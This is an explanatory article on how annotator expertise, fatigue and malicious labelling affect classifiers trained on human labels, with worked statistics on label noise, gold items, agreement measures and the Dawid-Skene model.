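# Annotator expertise, fatigue and malicious behaviour in human-in-the-loop machine learning

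## How people's labels train a classifier, and how the people fail

A classifier is a program that sorts items into categories, such as messages into abusive and acceptable, or scans into healthy and diseased. Most classifiers learn from examples already labelled with the right category, and for many tasks people supply the labels. Machine learning is "human-in-the-loop" when people label examples or correct output while the classifier develops.

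Annotators, the people who assign labels, can be researchers, domain experts, company employees, student assistants or crowdworkers, who pick small paid tasks from an online platform (Beck, 2023, *Quality aspects of annotated data*). Any of them can get a label wrong. Some don't know enough for the task, others tire or click through without looking, and a few want the classifier to fail. These failures damage the labels in different ways, and a remedy for one can be useless against another.

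### The labelling loop and its vocabulary

A team writes instructions, draws items from a pool and sends each item to one or more annotators. If several people label the same item, the team aggregates their answers into a single label or a probability, most simply by majority vote. It then trains the classifier on the results and tests it on items held back from training. Many projects stop there, but in active learning the team repeats the cycle, using the classifier to choose which items people label next. These are usually the items with the least certain predictions, since labelling them should change the classifier most.

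Letting the machine select the items is meant to reduce the number of labels needed, but *Design Patterns for Machine Learning Based Systems with Human-in-the-Loop* (2023), a catalogue of ways to set up such systems, notes that labellers often find a run of machine-selected items exhausting. *Improving annotator selection in Active Learning* (2025) describes a system that chooses the annotator as well as the item, on the grounds that concentration and mood affect the answers along with knowledge.

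Label errors train the classifier to make wrong predictions, and in active learning they also cause it to select the wrong items for people to label next. If the same people label the test items, predictions that repeat their shared mistakes count as correct, so the measured accuracy is too high.

Label noise is the difference between the labels a team collects and the correct ones, whatever the cause. To measure it, teams mix in gold items, whose correct labels they already know. They use an annotator's answers on these items to fill in a confusion matrix, a table giving, for each true class, the probability that the annotator assigns each label. Here is one for an invented annotator who checks messages for abuse but does not know the slang in some of them.

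| True class | Labels it "abusive" | Labels it "acceptable" |
|---|---|---|
| Abusive | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Acceptable | 0.00 | 1.00 |

Each row adds up to one. The annotator never flags an innocent message but misses three in ten abusive ones. If one message in ten is abusive, this person's overall accuracy is 97%, a high figure that hides the missed abuse. Someone who pressed "acceptable" every time without reading would score 90%. When there are no gold items, a statistical model that Dawid and Skene published in 1979 can estimate such tables from the annotators' labels alone.

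Raw agreement between annotators misleads for the same reason. Two people who each mark a random tenth of the messages as abusive will agree on 82% of them by luck (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9). Kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the two in fact agree on 90% of messages, kappa is 0.08 / 0.18, or about 0.44. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

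### What each failure does to the labels

Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, treat a label the way survey researchers treat an answer to a questionnaire, as a measurement with some error in it. They write the error as a sum:

error = β (item) + ρ (annotator) + σ (annotator, item, occasion)

Here β is the difficulty of the item, ρ is a lasting tendency of the annotator, and σ is whatever varies from one occasion to the next. In their fact-checking example, an annotator without medical knowledge marks a true claim about vitamin D and bone fractures as false both times it appears, an error that belongs to ρ. Another annotator correctly accepts that Venus is closer to the Sun than Earth is, but later rejects the same claim. This lapse belongs to σ.

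They then fitted a model of this kind to a dataset in which four annotators judged whether one sentence followed from the other in 500 pairs. Error rates varied most between items (a standard deviation of 0.74 on the model's log-odds scale), less between annotators (0.30) and least between occasions (0.22). The annotator figure is rough because there were only four annotators, and the occasion figure reflects tiredness as well as anything else that changed between occasions. Still, all three components were present, so treating label noise as a single quantity discards information that a team could use.

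Annotators who lack expertise make stable errors that cluster on certain classes or items. The annotator in the table above will miss the same slang tomorrow. Asking more people helps only if they do not share the gap. If three annotators are each right 80% of the time and their mistakes are independent, their majority vote is right about 90% of the time. But if all three misread the same slang, the majority vote is wrong too, and the remedy is to find or train an annotator who knows the slang.

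Fatigue lowers an annotator's accuracy over the course of a shift. Suppose an annotator labels 95% of items correctly in the first half and 75% in the second. A single confusion matrix for the day shows 85% accuracy, which hides the decline. The annotator knows the task, so the team shouldn't need to replace them. It can respond with a break, a shorter shift or less weight on the late labels, but it has to record when each label came in.

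A spammer is an annotator whose labels carry no information about the true class. The rows of a spammer's confusion matrix are identical, because the chance of each answer is the same whether or not the message is abusive. This is true of annotators who always give the same answer and of those who answer at random. The spammer score measures how close an annotator is to being a spammer. Statistical correction can't recover the true class from a spammer's labels, but a team can identify and ignore them, preferably before paying for more.

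Labels from an adversary who deliberately reverses every answer are more useful than a spammer's, because a team that notices can flip them back. A competent adversary will therefore answer honestly on nearly everything and lie on a few chosen items, such as messages that mention one company. The adversary's confusion matrix then looks excellent. Gold items catch the lies only if some of the targeted items happen to be gold items, so the defence has to limit how much any one person's answers can affect the classifier.

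### How label noise reaches the classifier

Pure chance is the mildest case. Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, sets out the standard model for a two-class task, in which every label flips independently with the same probability p, below one half. Take a classifier whose true error rate is R. It disagrees with a noisy label in two situations: it is wrong and the label survived, or it is right and the label flipped. Adding them up gives

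R(1 − p) + (1 − R)p = p + (1 − 2p)R

Since 1 − 2p is positive, a classifier with a lower true error also disagrees less often with the noisy labels, on average. Given enough noisy labels, the classifier that fits them best is therefore also the one that fits the truth best.

Random label flips also leave the decision boundary unchanged. Let q be the true probability that an item is positive, and p the probability that its label is flipped. *Hypothesis Testing for Class-Conditional Label Noise* (2021) shows that, after the flips, the probability of a positive label minus 0.5 equals (1 − 2p)(q − 0.5). When p is below 0.5, this has the same sign as q − 0.5, so a classifier with a threshold of 0.5 makes the same decision as before.

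Random noise increases the number of labels needed to train a classifier. When p, the share of labels flipped, is 30%, two classifiers with true error rates of 5% and 10% disagree with the noisy labels 32% and 34% of the time. The gap between them shrinks from five points to two, so detecting it takes many more labels. *Crowdsourced PAC Learning under Classification Noise* (2019) gives the standard bound, in which the number of labels grows by a factor of 1/(1 − 2p)². That factor is about 1.6 when 10% of labels flip, 6.25 at 30% and 25 at 40%. It isn't clear that better training methods can avoid this increase. *Retraining with Predicted Hard Labels Provably Increases Model Accuracy* (2024) proves a lower bound for any classifier in the setting it analyses, and that bound depends on p in the same way.

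Even when label errors leave the ideal boundary between classes unchanged, a given method may not find it. Cannings, Fan and Samworth (2018), in *Classification with imperfect training labels*, simulated a task in which 90% of items belonged to one class, and flipped 30% of the training labels at random. The best possible error rate was 7.0%. With enough data, nearest-neighbour classifiers, which give each item the majority label among similar items, came close to that rate. So did support vector machines, which separate the classes by a wide gap. Linear discriminant analysis, which fits a bell curve to each class, stayed noticeably worse however much data was used. In their theory, this is due to the unequal class sizes.

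*Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (2017) found in experiments that deep neural networks can learn from very noisy labels if the training set also contains enough correct ones. The number of correct labels needed rose slightly faster than the ratio of noisy labels to clean ones. However, clean labels always gave better results than noisy ones for the same amount of training data.

Errors that run in one direction are worse, because they move the decision boundary. The annotator in the table labels 30% of abusive messages acceptable and makes no mistakes the other way. A message with true probability q of being abusive therefore receives the label "abusive" with probability 0.7q. A classifier that learns these labels perfectly and applies a threshold of 0.5 will flag the message only if 0.7q exceeds 0.5, or q is above about 0.71, so a message that is 65% likely to be abusive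 gets through. Collecting more labels from the same annotator brings the classifier closer to this wrong threshold instead of correcting it.

Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, give the general formula for the shift and show how to correct it. If a fraction a of positives and a fraction b of negatives carry the wrong label, the threshold on the true probability moves from 0.5 to (0.5 − b)/(1 − a − b). In this example, the classifier should flag a message when the predicted probability of an "abusive" label passes 0.35, the value of 0.7q when q is 0.5. The correction requires either an estimate of the two error rates, which a confusion matrix provides, or some way of tuning the cut-off.

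It also assumes that all abusive messages are equally easy to miss, but annotators who lack expertise usually miss some kinds more than others. Suppose an annotator catches every ordinary insult and misses 80% of the coded ones. A coded insult that is certainly abusive is then labelled "abusive" only one time in five, so the classifier learns to let it through while still catching ordinary ones. No single cut-off works for both groups. Cannings and colleagues show that the error rate can vary from item to item without moving the ideal boundary, so long as it stays below one half and is the same for both classes at each point. A blind spot for coded insults breaks this condition because the annotator's errors on them run mostly in one direction.

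The damage a malicious annotator can do depends on who picks the items to corrupt. Diochnos separates noise, where chance decides which labels can be tampered with, from poisoning, where an adversary selects the targets. Under the noise model, if the adversary can change only the label, learning remains possible in principle with almost half of the labels exposed. An adversary who chooses the items can reverse the classifier's predictions on a group that makes up 4% of the data by corrupting a little over half of the labels in that group, or about 2% of the total. Diochnos works out an attack of this kind for a simple family of classifiers. Crowdworkers who select their own tasks are closer to the poisoning case than staff who receive items at random.

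Annotators who write the items as well as label them have even more power. Kearns and Li proved that if an adversary can replace whole examples, even ones chosen at random, no general guarantee of an error rate below ε is possible once the share of replaced examples reaches ε/(1 + ε). For a target of 5% error, that share is about 4.8%.

### When a different answer is not an error

All of this assumes that each item has one correct label. Chew and colleagues consider that reasonable for tasks such as labelling handwritten digits or objects in a photograph. The assumption is harder to defend when annotators judge whether a joke is offensive.

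In *The Consensus Trap*, Munir, Mah and colleagues (2026) review 346 conference papers on annotation and argue that forcing annotators to agree loses information. Majority voting discards minority readings, they write, and a target for high agreement rewards teams for dropping annotators who dissent. They object to treating an annotator as a "noisy sensor" whose errors need correcting. Workers can also agree because they fear losing their pay and so guess what the client wants to hear. The review cites earlier work in which changing the make-up of a "jury" of annotators altered 14% of decisions about toxic comments.

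The 14% shows that the composition of the group matters, but not which group's answers a classifier should learn. The size of the review also does not measure opinion in the field, because its search terms included "epistemic justice" and "positionality", which will have drawn in critics of consensus, and the authors acknowledge leaving out journals and practitioners' writing.

Collecting extra answers gives better evidence that disagreement is more than carelessness. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) cites work by Pavlick and Kwiatkowski on the same sort of sentence-pair task that Chew and colleagues used. Disagreement persisted as more ratings came in, whereas occasional slips should have left one answer clearly ahead. The four annotators in Chew and colleagues' dataset also judged their own earlier answers two months later, which is a sensible test because a label that its own author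 rejects is an error on any theory of disagreement. Compared with other items, ambiguous items had about nine times the odds of a label that departed from the consensus, but only 0.68 times the odds of a label that its author later rejected (95% interval 0.50 to 0.92). The annotators largely stood by their minority readings. Both figures may be partly circular, since the researchers identified ambiguous items from the annotation patterns themselves.

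A single standard can still be justified. *Beyond Black-Box Labels* (Rair, Goupil and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes prescriptive labelling, which enforces one interpretation, from descriptive labelling, which measures how interpretations vary. A website with a rule against threats has to apply it to everyone alike, and its annotators have to follow the rule whatever they think of it. A single standard also makes annotators accountable. Without one, there are no gold items to check answers against, and nobody can tell from a single answer whether an annotator holds a considered minority view or clicked at random.

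Sometimes the categories are at fault. Rair and colleagues asked annotators to find sales arguments in commercial documents and sort them by type. Nearly half of the sentences that fitted any category fitted more than one, and the unstable judgements were concentrated in a few criteria. Those annotators needed better instructions, or permission to give two labels. Kappa alone would not have identified the problem, because vague criteria, overlapping categories and honest differences of opinion all lower it.

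The boundary between the two kinds of task remains poorly defined, as *Unpacking the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) concedes, and disagreement occurs even in medical diagnosis and part-of-speech tagging. A team can still decide what its labels are for before collecting them. Munir and colleagues make a good case for keeping the spread of answers when labels record how people react to something. Their argument is much weaker when a biopsy can settle what a scan shows, or when there is a right way to apply a written rule. In those cases, it makes sense to speak of annotators failing.

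### Who does the labelling now

Much of the research on annotators used crowdworkers, who for many years came largely from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace that opened in 2005 and paid a few cents a task. Amazon closed it permanently on 30 September 2026, after it had been shrinking for years. According to Amazon Mechanical Turk's *Mechanical Turk is no longer available* (2026), the closure also removed its workers from SageMaker Ground Truth and Augmented AI, two Amazon services through which companies ordered labels and human review. The Next Web's *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI* (2026) cites a 2023 study in which up to 46% of Mechanical Turk workers used AI models to do their tasks. It also reports that buyers are moving to firms such as Scale AI, Prolific and Mercor, and that the trade in expert annotation is growing.

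Mercor hires professionals to teach their own occupations to AI models. Lora Kelley reports in The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) that it pays 30,000 contractors more than US$4 million a day, an average of over $130 each. These professionals differ greatly from anonymous crowd workers earning cents, so findings about one group may not apply to the other. A contracted lawyer or doctor presumably knows more and has less reason to click at random, but nothing suggests that they tire any less. Munir and colleagues describe a shift from writing labels to checking labels that a model proposes, where annotators tend to accept any suggestion that looks plausible.

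## Measuring annotators with an answer key and without one

A team that hires annotators needs to know how often each person's labels are right, whether that person is a contracted doctor or an anonymous crowdworker. The most direct way to measure this is to compare the labels with an answer key, but somebody has to work out the correct labels first. Without a key, the team has to infer who is probably right from the pattern of agreement among its annotators.

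A worker's record on other jobs is a poor substitute for either kind of measurement. Mechanical Turk kept an approval rate for every worker, but *CDAS* (2012), which describes a system for crowdsourced data analysis, found that these rates were distributed very differently from the workers' real accuracy on a labelling task.

### Gold items: choosing, hiding and replacing them

Gold items measure normal work only if annotators can't pick them out, so teams scatter them among the ordinary ones. *Pushing the Boundaries of Crowd-enabled Databases with Query-driven Schema Expansion* (2012) describes a typical arrangement in which crowdworkers classified 1,100 films, including 100 gold ones, and the platform automatically excluded anyone who repeatedly got the gold films wrong. The method needs facts to check answers against, so according to the paper it is usually unavailable for qualities that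 depend on the viewer's perception.

Hiding gold items gets harder as a project goes on. An annotator who sees one gold item in every ten will exhaust a pool of 20 after 200 items and then start to see repeats. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) reports that workers recognise and flag repeated gold items. The team therefore has to retire old gold items and keep adding new ones, which costs money because experts usually write them by hand. *How Many Workers to Ask?* (2014) proposes starting with a small handmade set and using the crowd to produce a larger one. But the crowd may mostly supply items it already finds easy, plus a few on which everybody makes the same mistake.

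Gold items can also train annotators if the team shows them the right answer after each mistake, as *A Survey on Task Assignment in Crowdsourcing* (2021) suggests. Once an annotator has seen the answer to an item, the team can no longer use that item to test them.

The mix of classes among gold items matters as much as the number of items. If one message in ten is abusive and a team draws 200 gold items at random, only about 20 will be abusive, too few for a good estimate of how much abuse an annotator misses. It is better to make half the gold items abusive. If gold items are a tenth of the work, this raises the share of abusive messages that annotators see only from 10% to 14%, which few annotators will notice. The team then has to calculate accuracy separately for each class and weight the results by how common each class is in the ordinary work, because the raw gold score no longer reflects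 that mix.

The answer key may be wrong. Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter (2024), in *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty*, call the gold standards used in training "often biased and almost always noisy". Beck warns that treating experts' labels as gold can lead to over-reliance on them. Walter and Irwig, writing about medical measurement, warn against assuming that a senior clinician always makes the right diagnosis, because this biases the error rates estimated for everyone else. If the expert behind the key is wrong on 5% of items in a two-class task, an annotator who is right 95% of the time, with independent mistakes, will match the key on only 90.5% of items (0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05). An annotator who makes exactly the expert's mistakes will score 100%. A sensible precaution is to recheck any gold item that annotators with good records keep failing.

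### How many gold items are enough

A score on a few gold items is a rough estimate. The Wilson interval gives a range for the annotator's true accuracy, given a share p of correct answers on n items:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For a 95% interval, z is 1.96. The simpler textbook interval, p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n), is unreliable for small samples. For 18 correct answers out of 20, it runs from 77% to 103%, although accuracy cannot exceed 100%.

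| Correct gold answers | Score | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 9 of 10 | 90% | 60% to 98% |
| 18 of 20 | 90% | 70% to 97% |
| 180 of 200 | 90% | 85% to 93% |

With 20 gold items, then, a team can't distinguish an excellent annotator from a mediocre one. Estimates for a single class are even less precise. If the annotator from the previous section, who catches 70% of abuse, labels 14 of 20 abusive gold items correctly, the interval runs from 48% to 85%. With 70 correct out of 100, it narrows to between 60% and 78%.

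Uncertainty in an estimated error rate matters most when the team is thinking of dismissing someone. *Comprehensive and Reliable Crowd Assessment Algorithms* (2014) points out that two workers can have the same estimated error rate of one third when one of them was just unlucky on a single task. One error in three answers gives a confidence interval of 6% to 79%, whereas 100 errors in 300 gives 28% to 39%. Firing good workers by mistake also damages an employer's reputation, which makes it harder to attract others.

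Every gold item uses up an answer that could have gone to a new item. Liu, Steyvers and Ihler, in *Scoring Workers in Crowdsourcing*, work out the best compromise for tasks where people estimate a number, such as a price. In their simplest model each person has a constant bias, guessing too high or too low, plus random error with variance σ². The team estimates each person's bias from k gold items, subtracts it and averages the corrected answers. The expected squared error for an ordinary item is

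(σ² / r) × (1 + 1/k)

where r is the number of people who answer that item. One gold item per person doubles the error compared with knowing the biases exactly, and ten add only 10%. But more gold items also reduce r, because each person answers a fixed number of items in all. The best k is close to the square root of that number. For someone who answers 100 items, the exact formula gives 9. It rises to about 15 if people also differ in how erratic they are.

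A team can use fewer gold items per person if it scores annotators jointly on those items and on their agreement with one another on ordinary items. Liu and colleagues analyse a case with as many annotators as ordinary items, and find that the best number of gold items per person is roughly the number of answers each person gives divided by the square root of the number of ordinary items. With 100 answers each and 1,000 ordinary items, that is about three. The saving depends on the statistical model being right, and joint scoring can do poorly if it isn't.

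These proofs cover numerical estimates and don't automatically extend to class labels. They are also about minimising the average error in the finished data, so nine gold items may be plenty for correcting an annotator's answers but far too few to decide fairly whether to fire them.

Practical rules that set gold items as a percentage of the work have a similar weakness. In the *CDAS* experiments, estimates of workers' accuracy stabilised once gold items made up more than 10% of the work, but the system needed 20% to meet every accuracy target that users set. In a 50-item job, 10% is only five gold items, and the table above shows that even ten provide little information.

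### Repeated items

A team can test annotators' consistency without an answer key by showing them the same item twice, far enough apart that they forget their first answer. In Chew and colleagues' dataset, described in the previous section, four annotators reviewed their own labels after two months.

Repeats put a ceiling on accuracy. Suppose an annotator answers a two-class item correctly with probability a, independently on each occasion. The two answers match with probability

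a² + (1 − a)²

An annotator who gives the same answer on 90% of repeated items can be at most about 95% accurate, and at 70% the limit is about 82%. If the annotator remembers their first answers, the match rate and the accuracy limit calculated from it will both be too high.

Consistent answers to repeated items don't guarantee any minimum accuracy. An annotator who presses "acceptable" every time is perfectly consistent, and so is one who misreads the same slang every time. Repeats measure errors that vary from one occasion to the next, so they don't detect lasting gaps in knowledge.

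### Why agreement does not establish accuracy

Comparing annotators with each other can miss the same kind of error. Suppose 100 of 1,000 messages are abusive and 40 of those use coded slang. Two annotators who don't know the slang both flag the 60 plain insults and pass everything else. They agree on every message, so kappa is 1, but they have missed 40% of the abuse.

Passonneau and Carpenter, in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, report that annotators marking names in a collection of texts tended to miss the same hard-to-identify names, which raised their agreement. In the extreme case, two annotators who always give the wrong answer in a two-class task agree perfectly.

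Low agreement doesn't prove that the labels are bad, either. Two annotators who are each right 90% of the time on both classes and make independent mistakes agree on 82% of items. If the classes are equally common, kappa is 0.64. If 95% of items belong to one class, kappa drops to 0.25, although the annotators are just as accurate. Kappa also can't show which of two annotators who disagree is better. Passonneau and Carpenter also criticize the common practice of measuring agreement on a small sample and then having one person label the rest, without checking that the sample is representative.

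### Majority voting and weighted voting

Majority voting gives everyone's answer the same weight, which wastes information if the team knows that some annotators are better than others.

Weighted voting gives each annotator's vote a weight and chooses the answer with the largest total. In a two-class task with equally common classes and independent mistakes, the best weight for someone with accuracy p is the logarithm of the odds of being right, log(p / (1 − p)). This is 2.20 for an annotator who is right 90% of the time and 0.41 for one who is right 60% of the time, so a single 90% annotator outweighs five 60% annotators. Someone who guesses at random gets a weight of zero. Someone who is usually wrong gets a negative weight, so their vote counts towards the other answer.

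Milder weights may change nothing, because with three votes, one annotator can overrule the other two only by having more weight than both combined. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) compared voting rules on simulated annotators and found that its own reliability weights gave the same results as a plain majority when three people labelled each item. The paper recommends log-odds weights or a full statistical model of the annotators.

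A team can use gold items to measure the annotator accuracies that the weights require. Without gold items the problem looks circular, because the team needs the correct labels to identify the good annotators, but has to know who those annotators are to determine the correct labels.

### The Dawid and Skene model

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate observers' error rates and the true answers together. They addressed a medical problem in which several doctors take a history from the same patient, their records differ, and nobody has the true answers.

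The model's unknown quantities are the frequency πₖ of each class k and a confusion matrix for each annotator j. The matrix entry θⱼ(k, l) is the probability that annotator j gives label l to an item whose true class is k.

It also assumes conditional independence, meaning that annotators make their mistakes independently once the true class is fixed. Two competent people will still agree most of the time, because they are looking at the same message. But if one of them misses that a message is abusive, the other is no more likely than usual to miss it too.

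Under this assumption, the probability of all the labels collected is

L = ∏ᵢ Σₖ πₖ ∏ⱼ θⱼ(k, yᵢⱼ)

where yᵢⱼ is the label that annotator j gave to item i. For one item, the formula multiplies the probabilities of the labels it received, supposing a particular true class, and then adds up over the possible classes. It then multiplies the results for all items. The aim is to find the class frequencies and confusion matrices that make L as large as possible.

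The answer has no direct formula, so Dawid and Skene used expectation-maximisation (EM), which alternates between two steps and usually starts from the majority vote.

1. **Expectation.** Treat the current confusion matrices and class frequencies as correct, and calculate the probability of each class for each item. For item i and class k it is proportional to πₖ ∏ⱼ θⱼ(k, yᵢⱼ).
2. **Maximisation.** Treat those probabilities as fractional answer keys, and recalculate the matrices and frequencies. If an item is 70% likely to be abusive, it counts as 0.7 of an abusive item and 0.3 of an acceptable one.

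No round lowers L, and the process stops when the numbers stop changing. The result may be better than nearby solutions but not the best overall. Ibrahim, Traganitis and colleagues (2024) therefore stress the choice of starting point in *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels*.

The result can contradict the majority, as an example from Passonneau and Carpenter shows. Class 1 makes up 20% of items and class 2 the rest. Two annotators answer "1" and a third answers "2". The first two wrongly answer "1" for 40% and 30% of class 2 items, while the third wrongly answers "2" for only 10% of class 1 items. Combining the class frequencies with the three answers gives class 1 a probability of 11%. A spammer's label has no effect on this calculation because it multiplies the score of every class by the same amount.

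### A worked example

The arithmetic is easy to follow in a simplified version with two equally common classes and a single accuracy for each annotator instead of a full matrix. Annotators A, B and C label six items. In the table, "110" means that A and B answered 1 and C answered 0.

| Item | Labels from A, B, C | Majority | Probability of the majority label, first pass | Second pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
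| 1 | 111 | 1 | 95% | 92% |
| 2 | 000 | 0 | 95% | 92% |
| 3 | 110 | 1 | 95% | 94% |
| 4 | 001 | 0 | 95% | 94% |
| 5 | 110 | 1 | 95% | 94% |
| 6 | 010 | 0 | 70% | 54% |

The first pass starts by comparing each annotator's answers with the majority vote. A matches it on all six items, B on five and C on three. Six items are too few to conclude that A never errs, so the calculation adds one imaginary correct answer and one imaginary wrong answer for each person. The accuracies become 7/8, 6/8 and 4/8. The odds of being right are 7 to 1 for A, 3 to 1 for B and even for C, whose answers so far look no better than chance.

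The odds for a label are the product of the odds of the annotators who chose it, divided by the product of the odds of those who rejected it. On item 3, A and B chose 1 and C chose 0, so the odds for label 1 are 7 × 3 / 1, or 21 to 1. On item 6, A and C chose 0 and B chose 1, so the odds for label 0 are 7 × 1 / 3, or 7 to 3. Both votes split two to one, but the result is 95% certain on item 3 and only 70% certain on item 6, because C, who dissented on item 3, is the weakest annotator, while B, who dissented on item 6, is a good one.

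The second pass scores the annotators again, this time against the probabilities. A chose the likelier label every time but now gets 21/22 of a point on each of the first five items and 0.7 on the sixth, for a total of 5.47. B gets 5.07 and C gets 2.75. After adding the imaginary success and failure, the accuracies are 81%, 76% and 47%. A's lead over B shrinks because it came entirely from item 6, whose label is no longer certain. The odds for label 0 on that item fall to about 1.18 to 1, a probability of 54%.

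A third pass reverses the answer on item 6. C's accuracy is now below one half, so C's vote for 0 is weak evidence for 1, and the probability of label 1 rises to 54%. With more passes, that probability settles at about 62%.

This reversal rests on very little evidence. A and B agree on five items, and C agrees with them on two of those. Someone labelling by coin toss would match them on two or fewer half the time. With six labels per person, the method can't distinguish bad luck from a real tendency to be wrong, and it doesn't warn the user.

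### Why three annotators can be enough

With plenty of labels, the estimates have a solid basis. In the simplified version, each annotator has a value a = 2p − 1, where p is the probability that the annotator is right. This value is 1 for someone who is always right and 0 for someone who guesses. If two people make independent mistakes, the rate at which they agree minus the rate at which they disagree equals the product of their values of a.

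Suppose A and B agree on 74% of items, A and C on 66%, and B and C on 62%. Subtracting each pair's disagreement rate from its agreement rate gives 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Multiplying the two differences that involve A and dividing by the third gives a², where a is A's accuracy minus A's error rate: 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64. So a is 0.8, and A is right 90% of the time. The same calculation, which needs no answer key, gives 80% for B and 70% for C.

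Two annotators would not be enough, because one agreement rate can't determine two accuracies. The calculation also fails if one of three annotators is a spammer, because that person's a is zero and the team would be dividing by zero. Ibrahim and colleagues give the general result for full confusion matrices, which is that three annotators suffice if they have labelled enough of the same items and none of their matrices is singular, which rules out spammers.

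The square root of 0.64 could also be −0.8. The agreement rates would be the same if all three people were wrong as often as they are now right, so the labels alone cannot rule that out.

### How the model compares with majority voting

*A Light-Weight, Effective and Efficient Model for Label Aggregation in Crowdsourcing* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) compared Dawid and Skene's model with majority voting on 20 real datasets. The model recovered 82.7% of the correct labels on average, against 81.5% for majority voting. It did better on 14 datasets and worse on six, but the advantage was not statistically significant (p = 0.147). A weighted vote that repeatedly updates its weights had almost the same average as the model, but beat majority voting more consistently (p = 0.012).

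Results differ widely between datasets, which the averages don't show. The table below gives the percentage of labels each method got right on seven of the 20 datasets. The last column shows results for a version of the model with a single accuracy per annotator.

| Dataset | Classes | Labels per annotator | Majority vote | Dawid and Skene | One accuracy each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| bird | 2 | 108 | 75.9 | 88.0 | 72.2 |
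| web | 5 | 88 | 73.1 | 82.6 | 84.0 |
| MS | 10 | 67 | 70.7 | 76.4 | 79.7 |
| CF_amt | 5 | 55 | 85.6 | 85.7 | 85.3 |
| CF | 5 | 4 | 88.4 | 79.7 | 88.0 |
| senti | 5 | 290 | 88.3 | 82.4 | 88.9 |
| fact | 3 | 3,771 | 90.2 | 85.1 | 90.1 |

The full model gained 12 points on the bird dataset and lost almost nine on CF. The simpler version avoided the three large losses at the bottom of the table but did worse than majority voting on the bird dataset. This suggests the bird annotators mislabelled one class more often than the other, which a single accuracy figure can't represent. A team with even a small answer key should test both versions on it before choosing one.

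Other comparisons look better for the model. Ibrahim and colleagues report that it cut the error rate from 34.9% to 30.0% on one dataset, from 21.3% to 12.0% on another and from 10.3% to 7.3% on a third. These results need some discounting because all three datasets are among the 20 that Yang and colleagues used, and the model won on all three there.

The 2026 paper on retail product names found an advantage of six to seven points over majority voting, with three to seven votes per item. The advantage was 3.0 to 3.5 points when the pool contained no adversaries, and 8.7 to 10.8 points when annotators missed positives more often than they raised false alarms, the case where a full confusion matrix should help most. But the annotators were simulated and made errors independently, as the model assumes.

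*Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models* (Wullschleger, Zarharan and colleagues, 2026) is the newest comparison on real labels. It adapts models from educational testing, which estimate each item's difficulty as well as each annotator's ability, and tests them on six datasets with known answers. On five of the six, the abilities estimated without the key closely tracked those estimated with it. The exception was a set of 50,000 images with three labels each. The adapted models recovered the correct labels best on four datasets, but by small margins. Dawid and Skene's model did well on photographs of animal species that look alike, where people confuse particular pairs of classes.

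The model can also save money, because its probability for each label makes cheap, noisy labels more usable. Passonneau and Carpenter collected up to 25 crowd labels for the dictionary sense of each use of a word, at less than half the cost of the conventional method with trained annotators. The model assigned most labels with high certainty, even for words on which the trained annotators had agreed poorly. However, that certainty is the model's own estimate and is only as reliable as its assumptions.

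### When the model fails

A model may have too few labels per annotator to estimate a confusion matrix well. For five classes, the matrix contains 20 independent numbers, and on the CF dataset the model had to estimate them from about four labels per person. The loss disappeared on CF_amt, where people supplied about 55 labels each, but each item there also received about 20 labels instead of six, so the extra labels per person may not be the only reason. The losses on senti and fact show that more labels don't always solve the problem. An average can also hide many people who labelled only a few items each.

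The usual remedies are to estimate fewer numbers, as in the single-accuracy version, or to add imaginary answers, as in the worked example. *A Hierarchical Bayesian Model of Crowdsourced Relevance Coding* (Carpenter, 2011) refines the second idea by estimating what annotators are like as a group and using that as a starting assumption about each one. An annotator with four labels then gets an estimate close to the group's, while one with 400 gets an estimate based mostly on their own labels.

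**Errors that annotators share.** Suppose a third annotator, who knows the slang, joins the two who don't in labelling the 1,000 messages. The 40 coded insults now get two votes to one for "acceptable". Starting from the majority vote, the model estimates the novices' accuracy at 100% and the expert's at 96%, because it counts the expert's 40 correct labels as false alarms. The true figures are 96% for the novices and 100% for the expert. More items of the same kind would make the estimates look more precise without correcting them.

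Shared errors are common because annotators often have similar backgrounds. Beck cites an experiment in which non-native English speakers marked significantly fewer tweets as hateful than native speakers did. People who went through the same training may also make the same mistakes. Difficult items can lead any group to make shared errors, which is why later models add a term for difficulty. Annotators who collude produce shared errors deliberately.

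One response is to estimate which annotators tend to err together. Ibrahim and colleagues describe a method that groups people by the correlations between their answers, combines the labels within each group, and then combines the groups. It did better than the ordinary model in a simulation with 80 annotators in four groups. The most accurate method in the tests by Yang and colleagues also estimates correlations between annotators. It averaged 83.9% accuracy, significantly better than majority voting, but took more than four hours on the largest dataset, compared with 37 seconds for Dawid and Skene's model. Neither approach can resolve the slang example, where one expert disagrees with two people who always agree with each other, because the labels don't show whether those two know the slang or share the same misunderstanding.

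The same weakness affects tasks where people legitimately disagree. Wullschleger and colleagues warn that ability estimates may be unfair to annotators with valid minority views, because the model counts their disagreement as error.

Suppose three annotators misread the instructions and are each right only 30% of the time. Their majority vote is right on about 22% of items. Starting from that vote, the model will estimate that all three are 70% accurate and reverse most of the labels. This is the −0.8 solution from the previous example. It fits the data exactly as well as the true solution, and starting from the majority vote selects the solution in which most annotators look competent.

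That is usually the right choice. Passonneau and Carpenter found no sign of adversarial labelling in any dataset they had collected, and majority voting was right more than 80% of the time on average across the 20 datasets. But a confusing instruction or an inverted rating scale could mislead a whole pool of honest annotators.

The model gives each annotator one confusion matrix for the whole job, so it averages over changes in accuracy, such as a drop when the annotator tires in the afternoon.

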